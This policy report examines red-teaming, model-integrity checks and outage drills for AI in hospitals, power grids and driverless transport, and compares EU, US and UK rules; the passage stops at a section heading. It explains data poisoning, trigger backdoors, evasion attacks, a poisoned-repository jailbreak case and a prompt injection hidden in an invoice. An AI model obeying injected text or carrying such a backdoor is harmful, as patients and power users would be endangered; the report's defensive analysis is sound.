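# Mandatory Red-Teaming and Model-Integrity Checks for AI in Hospitals, Energy and Transport

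## Where AI is used in essential services and how it can fail

Critical infrastructure means services whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. Hospitals, electricity companies and transport operators provide such services, and they now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that people or simpler software did before, such as sorting medical scans, forecasting electricity demand and driving cars. A wrong output from one of these AI systems can injure someone or stop a service.

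Regulators could require three safeguards against such failures. In red-teaming, an authorised team acts as an attacker or hostile user to find failures before others do. A model-integrity check tests whether the model in use is the approved one, has no unauthorised changes and still behaves as approved. In a disruption drill, staff practise keeping a service running while an AI system is down, compromised or under an attacker's control.

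Electric utilities already use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*). They also use it for facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). Regulators are only starting to oversee this use. New York's regulators opened an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards which information an AI system had used, or explain its actions.

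AI failures in essential services have different consequences from those in most other industries. *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), compares a bank with a utility. A model failure at the bank might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at the utility might cut off power and water.

### Operational technology and the Purdue model

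Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as breakers, pumps, signals and ventilators. Errors in OT can have physical effects that restoring a backup cannot undo, such as a pump delivering the wrong dose. OT also tends to run on older equipment, often without standard data formats, and some of it must respond within strict time limits that an AI system may not meet.

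Engineers commonly describe these systems with the Purdue model, which sorts an organisation's devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

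| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators (parts that move or switch something) | Supplies data for training predictive models |
| 1: Local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate a process automatically | Lightweight models that spot local anomalies, balance load or hold a safe state |
| 2: Local supervisory | Control software and operator screens for one process or line | Early warning of equipment faults |
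| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Systems that oversee a whole site, and archives of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Ordinary office and corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for business processes; threat detection across IT and OT data |

Predictive models, which learn from past data to estimate a quantity or assign a category, mostly work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in response to text, mostly work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the OT network. CISA and its partners advise, almost without qualification, against using language models to make safety decisions in OT.

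A system's level gives a first indication of its risks. Near the bottom, an output can move equipment before anyone can look at it. Near the top, a person usually has to act on an output before it affects equipment, but the system takes in far more outside material, including email and web pages. The levels are also less separate than they appear in the diagram. Some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so a level 1 controller can depend on another company's server.

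### Three illustrative systems

The rest of this report uses three systems as examples. They are simplified types, and real products vary. For each, it matters who the provider is (the company that builds or sells the AI system) and who the operator is (the organisation that uses it to run a service).

The first is a hospital model that estimates whether each incoming scan shows something urgent, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves suspect scans up the radiologist's reading list. A medical-software company provides it and the hospital operates it. It is allowed to reorder the list without approval but not to diagnose, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The model can cause physical harm by delaying care, because a patient whose bleed it missed waits behind routine cases while the damage grows. Its errors can kill even though it runs on the hospital's IT network and controls no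 equipment, and so has no obvious place in the lower half of the Purdue model.

The second is a grid model that forecasts load (total demand for electricity) and advises on dispatch (which power stations run and at what output). A software or cloud company provides it and an electricity company operates it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists one real pairing for forecasting, between Google and Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina. The illustrative model may produce forecasts and a recommended schedule by itself, but a control-room operator must approve the schedule. If the forecast for a freezing evening is much too low, the company may have too little generation ready and have to cut off whole districts, leaving people without heating or powered medical equipment at home.

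That approval step may weaken with time, because CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed. There is also pressure to give such systems a larger role. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) describes how the US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The agenda for the National Academies' October workshop, *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026), included the question of whether autonomous grid operation is a realistic prospect.

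The third is a driverless taxi fleet. One company builds the driving system and runs the service, so it is both provider and operator, although a developer could also sell its system to a separate taxi firm. The AI steers, brakes and accelerates without a person, and a wrong output can cause a collision within a second. Remote staff can help a stuck car, but they cannot react in time to a child stepping off the kerb. Because every car runs the same software, a faulty update can affect the whole fleet at once, and stalled cars can block ambulances.

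### Ways of failing

Several kinds of failure happen only when someone attacks the system. In *data poisoning*, the attacker plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from. Someone with access to the electricity company's archive could alter the readings for past cold evenings so that the next version of the grid model underestimates demand on such evenings.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A scan model with a backdoor might perform well on every test image but rank any scan with a particular small mark in one corner as routine. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering directly with the finished model. This has already happened outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that were later used to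 train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. The text gave users a way past the model's safety restrictions. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes the case and stresses that the researcher worked alone.

In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters an input to make the model produce a mistake, without changing the model itself. For example, an attacker could put stickers on a stop sign so that the taxi's vision system classifies it as some other sign.

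*Prompt injection* is the counterpart for language models, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A supplier's invoice might contain an invisible line telling a utility's AI office assistant to mark a transformer inspection as complete. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning dated 5 December, lists emails, vendor invoices and customer tickets as possible carriers. The FBI recommends that any system that reads untrusted outside material be technically unable to make payments, modify records or change settings until a person has validated the action.

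Other failures can happen without an attacker. *Drift* is a loss of accuracy over time that occurs when the data a model receives start to differ from the data it was trained on. If the hospital buys a new scanner that produces images with a different contrast, the scan model may start to miss bleeds it used to catch, even though nobody has changed the model.

*Plain error* covers cases where the model is simply wrong. A driverless taxi may misjudge an overturned lorry because its training data contained hardly any. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that this weakness is worst in a crisis, because systems built for uncertainty that can be modelled statistically struggle with cascading failures outside their training assumptions. It concludes that AI in infrastructure should have only bounded autonomy. Too many false alarms can also do harm, by causing needless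 shutdowns and distracting the people who have to respond.

Finally, a service can *lose an outside supplier*. If the scan model runs on its provider's cloud and the cloud goes down, the reading list reverts to order of arrival, perhaps in many hospitals at once. Pendleton and colleagues cite several large cloud outages as evidence that this concentration is dangerous. They add that AI in turn depends on data centres, power, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable the grid model just when the control room is trying to restore supply.

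Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of deliberate tampering with a model by their purpose. *Model sabotage* makes a model less capable or wasteful of computing power, while *model subversion* makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from systematic political bias, through backdoors, to what they call secret loyalties, where a model would pursue an attacker's interests across many situations without any trigger. Poisoning can serve either purpose. Altering records to make the grid model's forecasts generally unreliable is sabotage. If the poisoned model instead forecasts accurately until an attacker supplies a certain pattern of readings, and then recommends shutting down the wrong power station, it has been subverted.

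Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because performance monitoring and capability tests reveal it. That requires someone to be measuring performance, and the complaint that some utilities cannot reconstruct what their AI did suggests that this can't be assumed. Accuracy also falls in much the same way whether the cause is sabotage or drift, so an operator who notices a decline still has to find the cause. Their analysis also concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, whereas much of the AI at levels 0 to 3 is small predictive models with narrow tasks. An attacker might be able to cause a blackout just by making a load forecast less accurate.

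### What each safeguard tests

A red team tests whether someone can make the system do harm. It might put stickers on road signs in front of a test car, or send the utility's office assistant a poisoned invoice. An integrity check tests whether the model in service is still the one that was approved and still performs as it did at approval. A drill tests whether staff can notice a problem, switch to a fallback mode (the tested way of running the service without the AI) and keep patients or passengers safe.

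A system that passes one of these tests may not pass the others. Suppose a red team attacks the scan model in March and finds nothing serious, and the provider installs an update in April. The March result applies to software that the hospital no longer runs, and without an integrity check the hospital may not know that the software has changed.

A hospital can compare the model's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, with the fingerprint of the approved version. If the two match, the hospital has good evidence that nobody has changed the file since approval. The match doesn't rule out poisoning before approval, because the approved file would already contain the backdoor. It also doesn't rule out evasion or drift, which leave the file unchanged. To detect drift, the hospital needs the other half of an integrity check, which is to measure the model's performance again.

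A model that is authentic, accurate and hard to attack can also become unavailable for a day if the provider's cloud fails. Patient care then depends on whether staff can still sort scans by hand, and CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI. An announced outage drill can show that a radiology department's fallback mode works, but it doesn't test whether anyone would notice a model that stays online and ranks the wrong scans first.

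### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

All the deliberate attacks described so far target infrastructure AI, whether the model itself, its training data or its inputs. Attackers can also use AI as a tool to break into computer systems, including systems that contain no AI. A hospital with no AI of its own faces only this second kind of attack. Most of the official warnings from late 2026 also concern the second kind, so they are weak evidence about how often anyone tampers with the models that services rely on.

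Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported on 24 November in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The centre attributes the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents carry out an intrusion largely by themselves. The best known is Artex. An FBI notice, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists energy and healthcare among the sectors that attackers have targeted with Artex since August. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim.

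In its 5 December warning, the FBI also said that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted multiple critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. (The FBI uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI; Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, traces the term to an executive order.) The technical traces it lists include probes of login services, password guessing and the collection of data from personnel software. These involve business networks (levels 4 and 5), which are well above the systems that control breakers and pumps. Attackers may be getting closer to those systems. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, writes that state-backed attackers are already mapping the control loops of physical equipment, though Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security for such equipment. In *Cyber chief*,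 a November 2026 announcement, the NCSC warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

Martin reports that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses, that the frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect for now, and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen. However, one kind of attack can lead to the other. An intruder who uses an AI tool to steal an engineer's password may gain access to the archived data used to train the grid model, and can then poison that data.

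The speed of these tools also affects how often organisations should test their defences. The FBI warns that periodic penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a network, measures resilience only against attackers who work at human speed. It recommends automated testing as well. Tools for this are already available, since the frameworks that the NCSC describes began as red-teaming software.

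## What general AI and cybersecurity law requires

No cross-sector rule now in force in the European Union, the United States or Britain requires hospitals, electricity companies or transport operators to red-team their AI. The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) comes closest. It will require providers of certain systems to make them resistant to poisoning and evasion, but these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and leave out many of the systems that infrastructure operators use. European cybersecurity law already applies to operators but includes no test designed for AI models. The most relevant American and British texts are voluntary.

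### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

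Much therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component". Legislators changed the definition in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. The provider determines the intended purpose. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance, with no bearing on safety, does not qualify. Under a further paragraph, however, any system still qualifies if its failure "would endanger health and safety".

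The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (May 2026) interpret these terms. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They also narrow the infrastructure category. The operator must be a "critical entity", meaning one that a government has designated under a separate directive on resilience, as the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same software could therefore be high-risk at one electricity company and unregulated at a smaller one nearby. An operator does not have to tell its supplier that it has been designated, but its purchasing documents can require compliance with the high-risk rules.

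*Critical Infrastructure*, a help page from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives examples, some of which are hard to reconcile. Software that adjusts traffic lights is in scope. So is a real-time translation tool for transport staff, because drivers and control centres have to understand each other. The Commission excludes electricity demand forecasting because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a model that forecasts grid imbalances, although it acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. It reasons that there is no direct link between the system and the harm.

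Software that detects anomalies in grid data appears on both lists. It is in scope when it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, and out of scope when it flags anomalies for a human operator to check, though the same tool in a control room could easily do both.

The illustrative grid model would probably not be covered under these examples. That is hard to reconcile with the rule on failures that endanger health, since a bad enough forecast can lead to power cuts. The Commission wrote the examples before the Omnibus became law, so a final version may treat forecasting differently.

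Article 6(3) of the Act also exempts systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk of harm. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because directly protecting a bridge or a power line goes beyond the minor supporting tasks it covers. The Commission also excludes tools that serve only cybersecurity. A program that watches a utility's network for intruders is therefore not high-risk, even if an attacker who disabled it could then reach the controls.

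The hospital's scan model would normally come under the Act through product law, as a medical device. Annex III separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients, but a provider whose product fits both routes follows the device procedure. The driverless taxi falls under Section B of Annex I, which covers cars, trains and aircraft, and almost none of the Act's own duties apply there. Legislators instead expect the laws for each sector to adopt equivalent requirements "in due course". The Omnibus also moved industrial machinery into Section B. The scan model is therefore the only one of the three illustrative systems to which the Act's technical requirements clearly apply.

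### What Articles 9 and 15 require of providers

Article 9 requires a provider to run a risk-management process throughout the life of a high-risk system. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must also test the system before sale, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. For the scan model, the provider might decide that the model must catch a certain share of brain bleeds, and then measure whether it does.

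Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it names most of the attacks that a red team would try (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). A provider's security measures must address data poisoning, the poisoning of ready-made components used in training, evasion attacks (which the Act also calls "adversarial examples"), attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The article does not name backdoors, but the two kinds of poisoning cover the usual ways of planting one.

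Other parts of the article apply to failures that do not involve an attacker. A system must perform consistently throughout its life, so drift is a compliance problem as well as a technical one. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so a hospital can compare the model's later performance with that figure. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve robustness, but the Act does not require anyone to rehearse them.

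Most of these duties require a result without specifying the level to be reached. Systems need an "appropriate" level of accuracy and must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Measures against poisoning and evasion apply "where appropriate". No provision states how many altered scans a model may misread. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, concludes that both robustness and cybersecurity call for resilience against disruptions to performance. It also examines how hard the provisions may be to implement in light of recent machine-learning research. Article 15 leaves measurement to later work and requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

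If a high-risk AI system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets the relevant conditions there, it also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. The rule saves duplicate paperwork, but it also means that protection against poisoned data may depend on how well assessors under a general product-security law understand machine learning. It does not apply to the scan model or the taxi, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and motor vehicles.

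### Who carries out the assessment

Providers of the infrastructure systems in Annex III assess their own systems. Under the Article 43 procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act and then declares that the system conforms, with no outside body involved. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph) of the Omnibus, outside assessment under Annex III currently concerns only biometric systems such as face recognition. A company that sells traffic-light software can therefore design the tests, run them and judge the results itself.

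Products under Section A of Annex I follow the assessment procedure in their own product law. For a medical device in the high-risk class, that generally means review by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The notified body must consider the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it may then lift the matching AI Act duties, including Articles 9 and 15. It is therefore still undecided how much the notified body will examine under the AI Act.

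A later change to the system can require a new assessment. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Routine retraining that the provider described in advance may not count. Whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, so a hospital that retrained the scan model on its own patients' data could become the model's provider.

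For such cases the Omnibus strengthened the original provider's duty to help the new provider. The original provider must share documentation and known failure modes and, where relevant, give technical access for testing and validation. Suppliers of models and components that go into a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and access they will give. These clauses help red teams, who often cannot examine a purchased model without the seller's cooperation. But the clauses benefit the party that counts as the provider, and they give an ordinary operator no general right to test what it has bought.

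Operators have separate duties under Article 26, including following the instructions for use, assigning competent people to oversee the system and monitoring how it works. The article does not require them to test the system by attacking it or to practise working without it.

### Where the Act does require adversarial testing

Article 55 of the Act explicitly requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. These models are the largest, and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained power to enforce it a year later.

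Articles 9 and 15 contain no equivalent sentence. A provider of traffic-control software might well hire a red team, since that is a sensible way to learn whether a system resists evasion, and a future technical standard may recommend it. But the provider could also argue that careful data controls and ordinary security tests satisfy Article 15. The Omnibus mentions red-teaming in an unrelated provision, which protects testers who check whether an AI system can produce child sexual abuse material.

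The duty to test therefore applies to the models furthest from the equipment. AI at the lower levels of the Purdue model consists mostly of small predictive models, which are far below the computing threshold. A utility's office assistant may run on a large model that its developer has tested for systemic risks, but the developer will not have tested it with that utility's invoices, permissions and maintenance records. These determine whether a hidden instruction in an invoice can change anything.

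### The new dates and the argument over them

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, which include traffic-light software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, which include the scan model.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers all units of the same type and model, so one early sale is enough. For example, a company that sells one copy of a scan model in July 2028 may keep selling the unchanged model to other hospitals in 2030. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were on the market earlier, and this deadline may apply to some public hospitals and state-owned utilities.

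The official reason for the delay is that European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that translate phrases such as "appropriate level" into tests, and governments were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise providers. In the Omnibus, the European Union concludes that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also names standards as a major difficulty that contributed to the extension.

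The Commission's classification guidelines were due on 2 February 2026 but appeared only in May, as a draft. The delay helped speed the Omnibus through, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The association adds that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

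There is also a good case against postponing the duties. Harmonised standards make compliance easier to prove, but providers can document their own tests without them, so the lack of standards could have justified a year or two of lenient enforcement instead. This would have been harder for small providers than for large ones, since they would have had to work out an acceptable level of robustness themselves. British and American agencies have also reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks during the months when the duties would first have applied, although most targeted ordinary networks.

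The exemption for older systems is harder to defend than the delay. Infrastructure operators keep equipment for a long time, so a private operator could run an exempt system for decades. It also gives providers a reason not to redesign a product, even when a redesign would make it safer.

### What NIS2 requires of operators

NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555) is the EU's general cybersecurity law for important services, and national laws that implement it already bind operators in many member states. It covers healthcare providers, energy companies and much of the transport sector. For electricity, *Annex I sectors of high criticality* lists transmission operators, producers, market operators, storage and demand-response providers, and charging-point operators. In road transport, NIS2 covers traffic-control authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, so whether it applies to a driverless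 taxi company is less obvious.

Covered organisations must take proportionate measures to protect their networks and information systems. These must include incident handling, backups and crisis management, supply-chain security, and procedures for assessing whether the protections work. Senior managers must approve and oversee the measures.

This law reaches further than the AI Act in one respect, because it applies whether or not a system is a "safety component". The grid model that the Commission would exclude from the high-risk class is still part of the electricity company's information systems, so the company has to protect the archive the model learns from and plan for the loss of its cloud supplier. A supervisor could reasonably ask for evidence that the fallback mode works.

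However, NIS2 does not specify any test of a model's behaviour. An operator could restrict access to the archive, patch its servers and rehearse a network outage, and still run a model with a backdoor that its provider introduced by accident. Whether "assessing effectiveness" covers evasion attacks or drift depends on national regulators and on the operator's own view of its risks.

### American guidance and federal orders

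The most detailed advice for operators is the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners. These include agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, so its audience extends well beyond the United States. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely, and train staff accordingly.
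2. Consider whether AI suits the job, which means examining the business case, the security of operational data and the role of vendors.
3. Establish governance, and test and evaluate models continuously.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, and include AI in plans for responding to incidents.

The guidance deals with all three safeguards in some form. It recommends regular red-teaming, and it addresses drift through monitoring and the manipulation of data and models through secure development and testing. The fourth principle gives operators a reason to rehearse an AI failure, since an untested incident plan may not work. But every action in the document is voluntary, and the agencies only "encourage" owners and operators to adopt the principles.

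President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order instructs federal agencies and places no new duties on hospitals. It directs CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, obtain cybersecurity tools, including access to advanced AI models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse, which operators may choose to join, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs.

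The order directs officials to develop a classified process for testing how capable AI models are at cyber operations. Developers of the most capable models may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This testing might show that a new model could help someone break into a hospital, but it would not show whether the hospital's own model for reading scans misses bleeds. The section also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

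The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, identifies gaps that could open if major developers decline to take part or if the review period is too short. It adds that the order relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. Although participation is voluntary, the briefing mentions that the administration required Anthropic, an AI developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

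Binding Operational Directive 26-04, a compulsory instruction from CISA to federal civilian agencies, followed on 10 June. It requires agencies to repair high-risk vulnerabilities quickly while deferring less serious ones (CISA, 2026). CISA linked the directive to AI's effect on the number of flaws people find and the time left to fix them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

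The directive binds agencies that run hospitals, utilities or transport services themselves, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs with its hospitals, but not private operators. It does not bind federal contractors either, as the law firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes. However, agencies must review their contracts with firms that support or operate their systems, so some private companies may face the same requirements as contract terms. CISA "strongly encourages" everyone else to take similar action. The directive concerns security updates for software, so an agency could comply fully without ever checking whether an AI model had drifted or learned from poisoned data.

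### The British code and the ETSI standard

The British government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, is voluntary but more specific about testing than the AI Act. It calls on developers to test models and systems for security before release, and on operators to test them before deployment with the developer's help. It recommends independent testers with skills relevant to AI, whereas the EU allows providers of infrastructure systems to do everything themselves.

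Under the code, developers should also publish cryptographic hashes (the digital fingerprints described earlier) so that others can verify a model's components. Developers and operators should watch for sudden or gradual changes in a model's behaviour, and should create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans. An operator that followed the whole code would have at least a basic version of each safeguard, but the code does not set a pass mark or a fixed schedule for red-teaming.

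ETSI, a European standards body, based its 2025 technical specification TS 104 223 on the code and later developed the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223. A hospital can make the standard enforceable against a supplier by writing it into the purchasing contract. Following the standard does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission assigned the Act's supporting standards mainly to two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC.

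The table sets out the main regimes. "Assessor" means whoever judges whether the system or organisation meets the requirement.

| Regime | Systems covered | Test required | Assessor | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III point 2 | Safety components in roads, utilities and digital infrastructure | Testing against preset metrics; resilience to poisoning and evasion; no named red-teaming duty | Provider | Binding once it applies | 2 December 2027 |
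| EU AI Act, Annex I Section A | AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | Same, unless the Commission accepts equivalent product rules | Depends on product law; often a notified body | Binding once it applies | 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Largest general-purpose models | Adversarial testing for systemic risks | Provider, under Commission supervision | Binding | Since 2 August 2025 |
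| NIS2 | Networks and information systems of covered operators | Assessment of whether security measures work; no AI-specific test | Operator, under national supervision | Binding through national law | National laws due by October 2024 |
| Joint guidance from CISA and partners | AI in operational technology | Continuous evaluation and regular red-teaming recommended | Operator | Voluntary | December 2025 |
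| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced models with strong cyber capabilities | Classified assessment of cyber capabilities | Federal government | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers and operators | 2 June 2026 |
| Directive BOD 26-04 | Federal civilian agencies' information systems | None for AI models; rapid repair of high-risk software flaws | Agencies, under CISA oversight | Binds agencies only | 10 June 2026 |
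| UK code and ETSI standard | AI models and systems generally | Security testing before release and deployment | Developer and operator; independent testers recommended | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Code 2025; ETSI specification 2025, later a European standard |

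## What medical, electricity and transport regulators require

Sector regulators already control how software may change once it is in service, which general AI law has barely addressed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some retraining of medical AI in advance. American electricity standards require operators to verify certain software before installing it, and UN vehicle rules require manufacturers to track the software versions in their cars. Rules on testing a model by attacking it are much less developed. When these regulators expect security tests, they mostly mean tests of the software and networks around a model, and no rule described below limits how often attacks may fool the model itself.

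### Hospitals: approving the device

No company may sell the scan model in the United States until the FDA has cleared it. The FDA classifies such products as "radiological computer aided triage and notification software", a category of moderate-risk device. The provider usually has to show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. It must describe the algorithm, set out its test protocol and submit results showing that the model triages effectively, for example by getting urgent scans read sooner. The test images must include enough cases from the relevant patient groups and imaging conditions.

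Congress added security duties in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which has applied to new applications since 29 March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features an attacker could exploit. The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components, including open-source ones. The maker must also patch known unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle and critical ones as soon as possible. Section 524B does not apply to devices whose makers applied before 29 March 2023 until a change requires a new application.

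The June 2025 version of the FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* explains what evidence reviewers expect. It treats any device with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect, so few modern devices fall outside its scope. Providers should map likely threats, feed the device malformed inputs and run penetration tests. They should report who did the testing, how independent the testers were of the developers, how long the work took and what it found. The guidance also recommends repeating security tests after release, for example once a year.

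This comes closer to compulsory red-teaming than anything in the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The guidance is not binding, but a provider that ignores it must satisfy the statute some other way. The weakness is that testers may well spend all their time attacking the login page and the update mechanism and never alter a scan.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, deals with the model more directly. It lists data poisoning, evasion, model theft and drift as threats that providers should consider. It also recommends reporting accuracy separately for different patient groups and planning how to monitor performance after sale. It sets no pass mark for resistance to attack, so the provider of the scan model would decide how many altered scans to try and how many misreadings to accept.

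### How a change control plan works

A provider must normally file a new application for any change that could significantly affect a product's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily do that. If every retraining had to wait for a review, providers might leave a drifting model in service. Section 515C of the same Act therefore lets the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out a range of later changes and the tests they must pass. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on these plans asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

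For the scan model, a plan might work as follows. The figures are invented.

1. Before sale, the provider lists the changes it expects to make. One is retraining on images from new types of scanner. Detecting spinal fractures could not go on the list, because it would change what the device is for.
2. The provider writes the protocol. This covers where new images will come from, who will label them and how the team will keep test images out of the training data. It also fixes the results that a new version must reach, such as catching at least 93% of brain bleeds on every type of scanner with no more false alarms than before.
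3. The provider assesses the risks of each change, alone and in combination. Retraining for new scanners might make the model worse on old ones.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
5. Two years later a hospital installs a new scanner and the model begins to miss bleeds. The provider collects images from it, retrains the model and runs the tests in the protocol.
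6. If the new version meets every criterion, the provider records the results, updates the information for users and releases it without a new application. If the version fails, the provider may not release it under the plan. A change outside the plan goes back to the ordinary rules.

The plan requires a new performance test whenever the provider changes the model, which is half of what an integrity check needs. Its main advantage is that the provider can correct drift in weeks. But the provider runs the tests and judges the results, which the FDA does not normally see before release. The hospital learns of each new version but gains no right to test it.

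Poisoning would be hard to catch this way, because a retrained model with a backdoor could still reach 93% on every scanner. A provider could include a search for hidden triggers in its protocol, and the FDA could press for one during review, but the guidance does not require one in every plan.

### Hospital AI that is not a device

Much of the AI used in hospitals needs no FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded administrative support software from the definition of a medical device, so a model that schedules operations, predicts how many beds will be free or drafts insurance claims needs no clearance. Yet a badly wrong bed forecast could leave an emergency department full and ambulances waiting outside.

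The 2016 Act also excludes some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for its advice independently. The scan model fails the first condition. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests drugs might meet both if it shows its reasons. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions and now tolerates some software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. The exclusion rests on the assumption that clinicians check the reasons, and the same assumption makes the approval step in the grid model fragile.

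States regulate the practice of medicine and could let AI take over a small part of it, under supervision that relaxes in stages. For example, a state could let an AI prescribe acne cream without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then check only a sample.

Regulators could use the same staged design for riskier systems, but with different thresholds. A hundred prescriptions without a serious error are still statistically compatible with a true serious error rate of almost 3%. That rate may be tolerable for acne cream, but a model that prioritizes brain scans for a radiologist would need far more than a hundred supervised cases before supervision was relaxed.

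### Electricity: duties on the operator

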